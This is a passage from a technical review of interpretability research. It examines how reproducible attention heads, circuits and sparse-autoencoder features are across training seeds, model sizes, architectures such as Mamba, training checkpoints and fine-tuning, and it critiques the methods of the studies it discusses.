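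A head's stability S is close to 1 if each of the other runs has a head with nearly the same attention pattern. In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLP layers, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the last layer. When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer of the other run, the scores rose slightly but the dip remained. Most heads had their best match at the same depth, but heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

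Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 percent of the way through the network.

### How unrelated heads can get a high score

Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so comparing runs requires a search for the best match, which raises the scores. If an anchor head has no real counterpart in another run, and its similarities to the eight heads there scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the largest of the eight will be about 0.71 on average, as high as the stability in layer 5. With 16 heads it will be about 0.76, which may partly explain why models with 16 heads per layer had a somewhat smaller gap between layers. Two anchor heads can also match the same head in the other run, so a layer can get a high score even if the other run has no counterpart for some of its heads.

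Attention to the first token is another source of similarity. Suppose that two heads both give 80 percent of their attention to the first token, and that each gives the other 20 percent to a different word. Their similarity is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

although they disagree about every other word. Gurnee and colleagues report that heads frequently put all of their attention on the first token, and they suggest that this works as an off switch. In GPT-2 medium, what the median head copies from the first token is about 19 times smaller than what it copies from an average token. The shared 80 percent would therefore contribute little to the output, while the 20 percent on which the heads differ would do most of the work.

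Bali and colleagues don't control for either effect. They report no chance baseline like the one that Gurnee and colleagues subtracted, and no version of the score that leaves out the first token. They did find that heads within a layer resemble each other least in the middle layers and most in the early and late ones. They treat this as a separate finding, but it could explain part of the dip, because when all the heads in a layer have similar patterns, almost any of them will be a good match. One remedy would be to subtract each head's average similarity to all the candidates from its similarity to the best one.

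The score can also understate how similar two heads are. If one head gives 90 percent of its attention to the first token and 10 percent to a certain noun, and another head does the reverse, their similarity is only 0.22, although both pick out the same noun. The score also ignores what a head copies from the tokens it attends to, so two heads with identical attention patterns can get a perfect score while writing different information into the residual stream.

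Searching for the best match and sharing the first token can only make heads look more alike, so neither explains the low scores in the middle layers. Those scores are therefore fairly good evidence that many middle-layer heads differ between runs. They are weaker evidence that these heads are less reproducible than early heads, because the early scores may be more inflated.

### Prompt length and weight decay

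Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They attribute this to the more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts. But part of the drop comes from the arithmetic of the similarity score. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens and a head in which every token attends only to itself have a similarity of 0.68 on a prompt of five tokens and 0.30 on one of fifty, although neither head has changed. In a short prompt there are few tokens to choose from, and the first token can only attend to itself, so a stability score means little without the length of the prompts.

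Bali and colleagues tried AdamW, a version of Adam with built-in weight decay, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. AdamW clearly increased stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP layers, but made little difference in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP layers. The models trained with AdamW predicted text about as well as those trained with Adam. In the 12-layer models, the AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate of the Adam runs, so the improvement there can't be attributed to weight decay alone.

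Weight decay could also raise the score without making the heads' functions more similar. Smaller query weights bring a head's attention scores for different tokens closer together. This spreads its attention more evenly, and evenly spread patterns resemble each other. For example, two heads might divide their attention between the same two tokens, with each giving more to a different one. Their similarity is 0.04 if each head's attention scores for the two tokens differ by 4, but 0.65 if they differ by only 1. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW made the heads' outputs smaller, but this is consistent with both explanations.

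### Whether unstable heads matter

Bali and colleagues tested whether the unstable heads have so little effect that a description of the model could safely leave them out. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much worse the anchor model predicted text. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the stability of the heads. The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative in later layers, meaning that removing less stable heads there tended to do more damage.

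This evidence is weak because, in a layer with eight heads, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.7 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the trend is real, though, heads differ from SAE latents in this respect, since masking the unstable latents in GPT-2 did little harm.

Bali and colleagues also compared the residual streams of different runs and found them consistently more stable than the heads that write into them. This is plausible, because differences between individual heads can partly cancel when their outputs are added. But they measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment, which mostly reflects the largest patterns in the activations, and the heads with the cosine similarity of attention patterns. A score of 0.9 on one measure does not necessarily indicate greater similarity than 0.7 on the other. The comparison would have been fairer if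 they had also applied centered kernel alignment to the heads' outputs.

### Looking for a head with a known job

Another approach is to define a job in advance and check which head does it in each run. Two studies did this with models from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). *PolyPythias* retrained five Pythia models with between 14 million and 410 million weights, giving ten runs of each size, including the originals.

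Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes. Trott scored each head by the average share of attention it gives to the token just before the current one, which doesn't require matching heads between runs. Previous-token heads appeared in every size at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their layer was less consistent.

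Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia-14M distinguishes the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" (meat) and "friendly lamb" (an animal). They measured how much of its attention each head gives from "lamb" to the word before it. In the original run, one head in layer 3 gave that word 76 percent of its attention on average. They repeated the measurement on nine other seeds. The attention rose between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all of them, but the head that gave that word the most attention was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

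Rivière and Trott suggest that different mechanisms may support the same ability, but the result directly shows only that the location differs. A head in layer 4 could carry out the same algorithm one step later, which would fit the weak universality found in the arithmetic networks. Even so, an edit that disables the relevant layer 3 head in one model would often disable the wrong part of a model trained from another seed.

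It is also uncertain what the heads in the other seeds do. In the original run, Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two main heads still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of" instead, so it was mostly attending to the previous token, whatever it was. They also ablated both heads, and the model got worse at separating meanings. They didn't repeat either test on the other seeds, so some of the heads they found there may just be previous-token heads.

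The cause of the difference is also unclear. Rivière and Trott say the seeds had the same sequence of training data, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, each seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was shuffled and packed into batches, so either change could have moved the head.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested all 50 runs on multiple-choice questions. Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy, except for two of the ten runs of the 410-million-weight model, in which the training loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped.

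To see where the two runs went wrong, the researchers recorded statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size and spread, and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth, and later returned to an earlier one. They departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy suffered. A reliable prediction of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method isn't a practical early warning yet.

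Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers to some questions. On two sets of science questions, each retrained model's answers agreed with the original run's with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, two runs give the same answer about 62 percent of the time. The tested models are small and get many questions wrong. Larger models that answer more questions correctly would have less room to differ.

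Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read seven properties from the activations, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. The classifiers did about equally well on different seeds. This shows that the runs contain similar amounts of information about these properties, but not that they store it in matching subspaces. The researchers measured angles between subspaces only for successive checkpoints of the same run.

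### From neurons to behaviour

| Level | Measure | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.3% to 4.2% of neurons |
| Heads | similarity of the best-matching attention pattern | 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5 of one 8-layer model |
| Residual stream | centered kernel alignment | higher than for heads, on a different scale |
| Average behaviour | accuracy on multiple-choice questions | similar in 48 of 50 runs |
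| Individual behaviour | kappa between answers | about 0.5 |

Agreement between runs seems to increase from single neurons to average behaviour, but the measures also become less strict. To match, a neuron has to respond like one particular neuron in the other network. Centered kernel alignment gives the same score however either network's activations are rotated, and two models can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Some of the increase would appear even if the networks had little in common internally. There is least evidence about subspaces, because none of these studies aligned the residual streams of two runs and checked whether a particular feature, such as one for plural nouns, occupied the same subspace in both.

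Whether the seed can be ignored depends on the observable X. In the inequality for scale separation, the architecture and training data would be the coarse part and the seed the fine part. If X is a model's accuracy, most seeds change it very little, and a description that leaves out the seed works well on average. It fails for the two outliers, so a bound that covered every seed would need a much larger ε. If X is the answer to one question, the seed matters even among the normal runs, and knowing the architecture and data is often not enough to predict it.

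## Networks of different sizes and at different points in training

Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads and Pythia-2.8B has 1,024, so researchers who compare the two look for heads that do the same job. They can follow each head directly between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared models of different sizes and at different points in training. They used the Pythia models, which share a type of architecture, were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text and have 154 checkpoints each. They measured performance on four simple tasks in models of up to 12 billion parameters, and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion.

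### A circuit for choosing a name

The task they studied most closely is indirect object identification, here with "Mary" as the answer to "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Other researchers had already worked out a circuit for this in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues found a similar one in Pythia-160M, with three steps:

1. Induction heads, which recognise repeated sequences, detect that "John" has appeared before. In larger Pythia models, duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence, also contribute.
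2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pass on which name was repeated and where it stands, which steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the prompt. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

Suppose that "Mary" is the correct name and that "Mary" and "John" both have a score of 5 before the last step. If the name movers add 3 to "Mary" and the copy-suppression heads subtract 1 from "John", "Mary" leads by 4. In GPT-2 small, the copy-suppression heads lower the score of the correct name instead, so the same type of head can help one model predict the correct name and hinder another.

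At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They then tested the three steps with path patching, which replaces one head's output with its value on a corrupted prompt and lets the change affect the answer only through chosen later heads. For each step, they calculated the share of the total effect that came from heads of the expected types. For example, if five heads affect the name movers with strengths of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the first two are S-inhibition heads, those two account for 5/8 of the effect, or 63 percent.

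### The same steps, different heads

Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed stable for the rest of training in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters; the 70-million model never learned the task. Most shares were above 50 percent, and for the last step they were above 70 percent. The timing was similar across sizes. Induction heads usually appeared soon after 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the improvement on the task. Larger models didn't always learn sooner. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned this task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion were about as slow as the 160-million model.

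Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which helps with sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", was in layer 5 for most of training. It lost this function towards the end, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a missing one, may contribute to this, but they didn't test it.

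Circuits in larger models also tended to have more parts. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.6 for choosing a pronoun, 0.72 for the name task and for verb agreement, and 0.9 for completing a year. These correlations come from at most six models, so only the last would be statistically significant by the usual test. Some growth is unsurprising because Pythia-160M has 156 heads and MLP layers in total, while Pythia-2.8B has 1,056. According to Tigges and colleagues, heads in larger models don't necessarily become more specialised, and more of them do the same job.

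The results are good evidence for a stable algorithm, although the tests are fairly coarse. The share of the effect reported for the last step combines name movers with copy-suppression heads, so it would stay the same if a model switched from copying the right name to suppressing the wrong one. For the first step, a head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average. Tigges and colleagues also inspected these heads' attention patterns, but they don't say what share to expect by chance. If 40 percent of heads qualified for reasons unrelated to the task, they would account for about 40 percent of the effect.

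Some of the turnover among heads may come from the instability of circuit searches. This doesn't explain the change in the name mover in layer 4, because that head had lost its ability to copy names.

These models are small by 2026 standards, and all belong to one family. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can learn. They consider it very possible that trends would differ on harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms. For simple tasks, researchers can analyze a small model to learn which types of head to look for in a larger one, but not where to find them or how many there will be.

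### How induction heads appear

Suppose a story introduces "Harriet Quill" and later mentions "Harriet" again, and each name is one token. An induction head makes "Quill" more likely to come next, but it relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At "Quill", the previous-token head records that the token before it was "Harriet". At the second "Harriet", the induction head uses this record to attend to "Quill" and copies it.

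Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training, in models of every size they studied. The models' ability to learn from earlier parts of a text improved at the same time. One plausible reason for the suddenness is that induction needs both an earlier head, which records the token before each position, and a later head, which reads that record. Neither helps with induction without the other. Once both have begun to develop, each makes the other more useful, and training strengthens them together.

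How sudden the change looks also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. From step 1,000 onwards, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, so a change that took 2 billion tokens could look like a single jump. The timing of the change is better established than its suddenness, since Trott found that previous-token heads also appeared after about 1,000 steps in Pythia models retrained from other seeds.

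An induction head can also become less important without disappearing. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which models lost the ability to learn from context after an early stage of training, or relied less on induction heads after memorising a task. Finding the same type of head at two checkpoints therefore doesn't show that the model's behaviour depends on it equally at both.

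### Features in smaller and larger models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAE latents from different models. Their main pairs were Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and two versions of Llama 3 8B. The models in each pair divide text into the same tokens, so the researchers could match every latent with the one in the other model whose activity correlated most strongly with its own.

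They then used two measures to check whether the directions of the matched latents were arranged similarly in both models. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) drops the dimensions with little variation and fits linear maps to align the two arrangements. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every pair of latents in each model and compares the two sets of distances.

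SVCCA is more permissive because a linear map can stretch a space as well as rotate it. Suppose three latents lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) in one model and at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2) in the other. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold turns one arrangement into the other exactly. But the first latent's nearest neighbor is the second latent in one model and the third in the other, so the distances don't match.

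The middle layers generally matched best. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues paired the latents at random. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. The two models therefore arrange these latents in related ways, but don't preserve most of the distances between them.

The researchers also measured SVCCA for latents that respond to words from the same category. Random pairings within a category scored between 0.05 and 0.17.

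| Category | Pythia-70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.60 |

All of these scores except the one for countries in Gemma were significantly better than chance. The concepts rank differently in the two columns, so the table doesn't show which ones models represent especially consistently.

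These scores describe only a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest examples shared no keyword, and cases where several latents matched the same one. This usually left about 20 percent of the pairs, and 7 percent for Llama, where SVCCA was 0.3. The discarded latents may represent features that only one model has, or may be products of SAE training. The researchers also matched latents using at most 30,000 tokens. A feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens would usually not have fired in that sample, so the study provides little evidence about rare features.

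### Transformers and Mamba

Replacing the architecture is a larger change. Mamba is a type of language model without attention heads. It reads tokens in order and updates a fixed-size summary, called a state, after each one. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia-160M, which was trained on the same text. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they looked for the Mamba latent with the most similar activity over a million tokens.

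They also made two comparisons within the Pythia architecture, which show how much disagreement arises without any change of architecture.

| Compared with | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing only the SAEs therefore produced most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect correlation. Retraining Pythia lowered the average by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba by 0.02. The 0.02 probably understates the effect of the architecture slightly, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search in Mamba had twice as many latents to choose from and was more likely to find a good match by luck. Comparing neurons instead of latents showed almost no similarity between the architectures.

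Matching latents also lay at similar relative depths. For example, a latent in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one around layer 6 of Mamba's 24.

More than 30 percent of Pythia's latents had a match with a correlation above 0.95. But the best matches were usually simple latents that fire on one token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. SAEs on random networks find many single-token latents too, so matches between such latents are only weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. Many of the more complex latents had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues think these pairs often share a theme but respond more strongly to different examples of it. A correlation of 0.5 could also mean the two latents detect related but different properties.

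Two later papers reach opposite conclusions about the same architectures. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) found no systematic difference between Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M, with 99.98 percent of Mamba's features near the top of a scale of overlap. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of features transfer between the architectures.

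The first figure is suspiciously high. Even two SAEs trained on the same network have more unmatched latents than it implies, so the measure may not separate good matches from bad ones. The similarity in the second paper is 0.78 for activations and 0.23 for function. Features may often fire on the same inputs but have different effects, which could reconcile the results. Wang and colleagues measured only which inputs make latents fire, so their average of 0.74 is compatible with this.

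Wang and colleagues studied function in one circuit, the induction circuit. They gave Mamba sequences such as "Harriet Quill … Harriet", changed the first surname, and patched individual paths to see which ones carried the surname to the prediction. The most important part was the state of layer 17. A short convolution in that layer, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines "Harriet" and "Quill" and writes the result into the state. When "Harriet" appears again, the model retrieves "Quill" from the state. Mamba writes the pair one token late, at the word after "Quill", and they don't know why.

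They conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This is true if the algorithm is described in three steps: join neighbouring tokens, store the pair, and look it up later. But any network that completes the sequence must somehow connect "Harriet" with "Quill", so the task itself requires part of the shared algorithm. A more detailed description includes the one-token delay, and at that level the two architectures differ.

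### Similar geometry without identical features

The Platonic representation hypothesis is broader than any of these comparisons. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that different networks converge on similar representations of the world as they become larger and better trained. Lan and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues' finding that this convergence occurs even between image models and text models.

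This similarity is mostly geometric. For example, a vision model may represent a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog close together, and a language model may do the same with the words "cat" and "dog". Two models can share this geometry without using the same features.

Suppose that two networks both place an elephant, a mouse, a lorry and a coin at the corners of a square:

| | Living | Not living |
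|---|---|---|
| Large | elephant (1, 1) | lorry (1, −1) |
| Small | mouse (−1, 1) | coin (−1, −1) |

A later layer in the first network reads the first coordinate, which gives the size. In the second network, a later layer reads the sum of the two coordinates, which is 2 for the elephant, −2 for the coin and 0 for the mouse and the lorry. All the distances are the same in both networks, but only the first network treats the elephant and the lorry alike. To discover this difference, a researcher would have to test what the later layers respond to.

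Lan and colleagues found that matched latents can fire on similar tokens even when their directions are arranged very differently. One set had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of about 0.03.

Measures of overall geometry can also miss rare features, as centered kernel alignment does, so two models could score as increasingly similar without sharing those features.

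If the hypothesis is correct, researchers might be able to learn a linear map between two models from their activations on the same inputs, then use it to translate a direction, such as one for politeness, from one model to the other. Lan and colleagues hope that steering vectors will transfer in this way. Each direction would still need a causal test in the second model, because a map that is accurate for most activations could be wrong for that direction.

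### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder, which avoids the problem of matching separate dictionaries, is an SAE that receives the activations of several checkpoints at once and describes them all with the same latents. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used this design:

f = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b)

âₜ = Dₜf + dₜ

L = Σₜ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖)

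Here aₜ is a token's activation at checkpoint t. The encoders Eₜ combine the activations from all checkpoints into one list of coefficients f, and the function σ makes most of these zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder Dₜ, which turns the shared coefficients into a reconstruction âₜ. The vectors b and dₜ are constants that the crosscoder learns.

As in an ordinary SAE, the loss L is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents, weighted by λ. In the simplest version, Ω leaves its input unchanged, so a latent's penalty at a checkpoint is its coefficient multiplied by the length of its decoder vector Dₜ,ᵢ.

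A latent's decoder lengths show when a feature exists. Suppose a latent has a coefficient of 3 on some token and represents something the model has learned at a late checkpoint but not at an early one. With a decoder length of 1 at the late checkpoint and 0 at the early one, its penalty is 3λ. If the early length were 0.5, the crosscoder would add a vector of length 1.5 that isn't in the early activation. This would increase the squared error by 2.25, if the reconstruction were otherwise exact, and the penalty by 1.5λ. Training therefore pushes the early length towards zero.

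A feature's decoder vector can also change direction between checkpoints, so a crosscoder can represent a feature that fires on the same tokens as before but lies along a different direction. It can't easily represent a feature that gradually starts to fire on different tokens, because all checkpoints share the same coefficients.

### When features appear, turn and disappear

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. They found two main groups of features. The first group was present in the random starting network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The second group began to form around step 1,000, some features abruptly and others gradually, and reached full strength at various later times.

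Most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. They were more persistent than this figure suggests, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000. A feature that first appeared at step 1,000 could be present in at most 21 checkpoints, or 66 percent, so one that lasted for more than 60 percent was present at nearly every checkpoint from then on.

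However, the method favours lasting features, because a latent that improves the reconstruction at 20 checkpoints lowers the loss far more than one that helps equally at a single checkpoint. A crosscoder with a limited dictionary may therefore leave out short-lived features, so there could be more of them than it finds.

The directions were less stable. For features that formed during training, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles on average. Ge and colleagues interpret this as a sharp rotation, but many of these features barely existed before step 1,000, and the direction of a very short decoder vector may be mostly noise. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway. The gradual rotation after step 1,000 is better evidence that the directions changed, although the final directions were still noticeably similar to those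 just after that step. A steering vector from an early checkpoint could therefore become less accurate even if the feature survived.

More complex features tended to develop later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which each feature was strongest, so they account for only about 10 percent of the variation in timing.

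In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The induction features appeared surprisingly late, since Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in smaller Pythia models after about 1,000 steps. Induction heads may provide a general ability to copy early in training, and the middle layer may later develop more specific features for repeated patterns. Neither study tested this explanation.

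A decoder vector's length shows that a feature is present, but not that the model uses it for a particular task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, addressed this by estimating the effect of removing each latent at each checkpoint. Their observable was the model's preference for verb forms that agree with the subject. If eₜ is the effect of removing a latent at checkpoint t, its relative indirect effect is

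RelIEₜ = |eₜ| / Σₛ |eₛ|

where the sum covers all the checkpoints under comparison. A latent with effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has relative effects of 10, 30 and 60 percent. Bayazit and colleagues applied this to models with about a billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. Here are some of their results for Pythia after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens:

| The latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
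|---|---|---|---|
| the word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied partly on word endings that often mark a plural. By 4 billion tokens, it also used a more general latent for groups of people. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, more general features gradually replaced language-specific ones.

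The latent for "man" lost nearly all its influence and later regained it, which a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would have missed. However, the formula behind these numbers ignores both the size and the sign of an effect. A latent that raised the preference for the right verb by 0.4 at one checkpoint and lowered it by 0.4 at another would get 0.5 for both. Bayazit and colleagues reduced the problem of size by studying the ten latents with the strongest effects at each checkpoint.

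OLMo's accuracy on verb agreement was mostly flat after 33 billion training tokens, but its activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. An earlier analysis of a model's features may therefore no longer apply, even if the model's score on a task is stable. Fine-tuning also raises the question of whether an earlier analysis still applies, and researchers have used crosscoders to compare models before and after it.

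### What a single checkpoint can show

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers rely too much on finished models. Most circuit studies examine one model, often at one checkpoint. If researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium, in a model trained from another seed, or at an earlier point in the same training run. The circuit is therefore weak evidence about how language models work in general.

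They cite Tigges and colleagues to argue that general claims should describe the overall mechanism, which stays the same while its individual parts change. A claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is therefore at the wrong level. Tigges and colleagues followed heads and whole MLP layers, not neurons, but the same argument applies. Biderman and colleagues add that even high-level mechanisms can differ between training runs, and that these differences can affect how models handle unusual inputs.

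A finished model can also contain leftovers from earlier training. In image classifiers, neurons that respond to a single class once looked like promising units for interpretation. Later studies found that such neurons could harm performance and were remnants of an early stage of training. Examining only the final network would have shown that the neurons existed and were easy to interpret, but not why they were there.

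Biderman and colleagues therefore want researchers to predict which mechanisms will form and test those predictions by changing the training process. In one study they cite, researchers changed when a model developed internal representations of syntax and confirmed that these representations led to the later improvement in grammar. Such an intervention gives stronger evidence than observing two curves rise at the same time, because a third factor could cause both to rise.

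The argument is weaker for someone who only needs to understand one model. If removing a circuit from that model reliably disables a behaviour, the result holds for that checkpoint whether or not other models have the same circuit. But the result can quickly become outdated as training continues. After 20 billion tokens of training, an engineer could have weakened Pythia-160M's ability to copy names by disabling head 6 in layer 4. By 40 billion tokens, the model could still do the task, but that head no longer copied names.

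## What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves in place

Many researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses the features it already has. Suppose a base model's tendency to refuse a request is 0.5h, where h measures how harmful the request is, and fine-tuning raises this to 4h. The model now refuses far more often, but h is the same feature, so earlier findings about it still apply. If fine-tuning instead added a feature for recognising questions about the model's own feelings, an analysis of the base model would miss it.

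The main reason to expect re-weighting is that fine-tuning uses far less computing power than the original training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They cite earlier studies in which the changes were mostly in the later layers and the weights stayed close to their old values, but they add that conclusive evidence is still missing. Small changes in weights can have large effects, so the closeness of the weights isn't enough to establish re-weighting.

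### Keeping track of boxes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis on entity tracking, the ability to remember facts about the things a text mentions. Their prompts described the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ended with "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. One of these, Goat-7B, was fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains only a small correction to each weight matrix.

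Researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that identifies which object is in a given box. The heads fall into four groups. Structure readers collect information about each box, position detectors find the correct object's position in the list, position transmitters pass that position on, and value fetchers look up the object there. To check that the detectors and transmitters carry the object's position and not its name, the researchers copied these heads' outputs from a prompt about the third box in one list to a prompt about the first box in another. The model then tended to name the third object in the second list.

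They next tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models. They kept the MLP layers and set all other heads to their average output.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

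Random sets of the same number of heads were right at most 1 percent of the time. In Goat-7B, the original 72-head circuit did better than the full Llama-7B model, but it accounted for only 7 of the 16 percentage points of improvement. A new search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72 and performed the same four functions. Even if a 175-head circuit contained all 72, the Jaccard overlap would be only 0.41, so by this measure a circuit that survived almost whole would look substantially different. The size of the new circuits is uncertain, because the search method gives no clear threshold for including a head.

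To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of selected heads from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B into Llama-7B while both models processed the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model, and copying the position transmitters' outputs produced a smaller but still large gain. The transfer works only if Llama-7B can use the copied outputs, so fine-tuning must have left the information they carry in largely the same directions.

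The result for the value fetchers is less informative than it looks, because these heads write the answer almost directly to the output. Copying their outputs into Llama-7B therefore also carries over the benefit of every improvement in the fine-tuned model's earlier layers. The position transmitters provide better evidence, because Llama-7B has to use its own value fetchers to get the answer from the copied position.

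### Nodes and edges

Llama-7B was already right about two-thirds of the time before fine-tuning, and a task it mostly failed might have needed larger changes. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore chose arithmetic tasks that base models do badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, fine-tuning all the weights of Pythia-1.4B raised its accuracy from 18 to 79 percent.

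Wang and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for circuits at successive checkpoints, keeping the top 5 percent of edges. For each step between checkpoints, they divided the number of changed edges by the number of edges in the first circuit, and did the same for nodes. On average, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes in two larger models, and with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components, whereas earlier work had found that it mainly adds new ones.

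This ratio is hard to interpret, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. If every node had 200 possible edges and two searches each picked a random 5 percent of all edges, the chance that a given node had no edge in a given circuit would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 30,000. The two circuits would share nearly all their nodes but only about 3 percent of their combined edges. Real circuits aren't random, but the comparison needs a baseline of this kind. Méloux and colleagues also found that circuit searches can return different edges even when the network hasn't changed. But the changes became fewer as fine-tuning went on, which noise alone doesn't readily explain.

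Wang and colleagues found better evidence that the edge changes are meaningful when they gave extra trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On the addition task, accuracy reached 82.7 percent, compared with 77.5 percent when they chose five layers at random. On number sequences, the figures were 92.2 and 81.7 percent. The changed edges therefore seem to mark layers where more training improves performance on the task.

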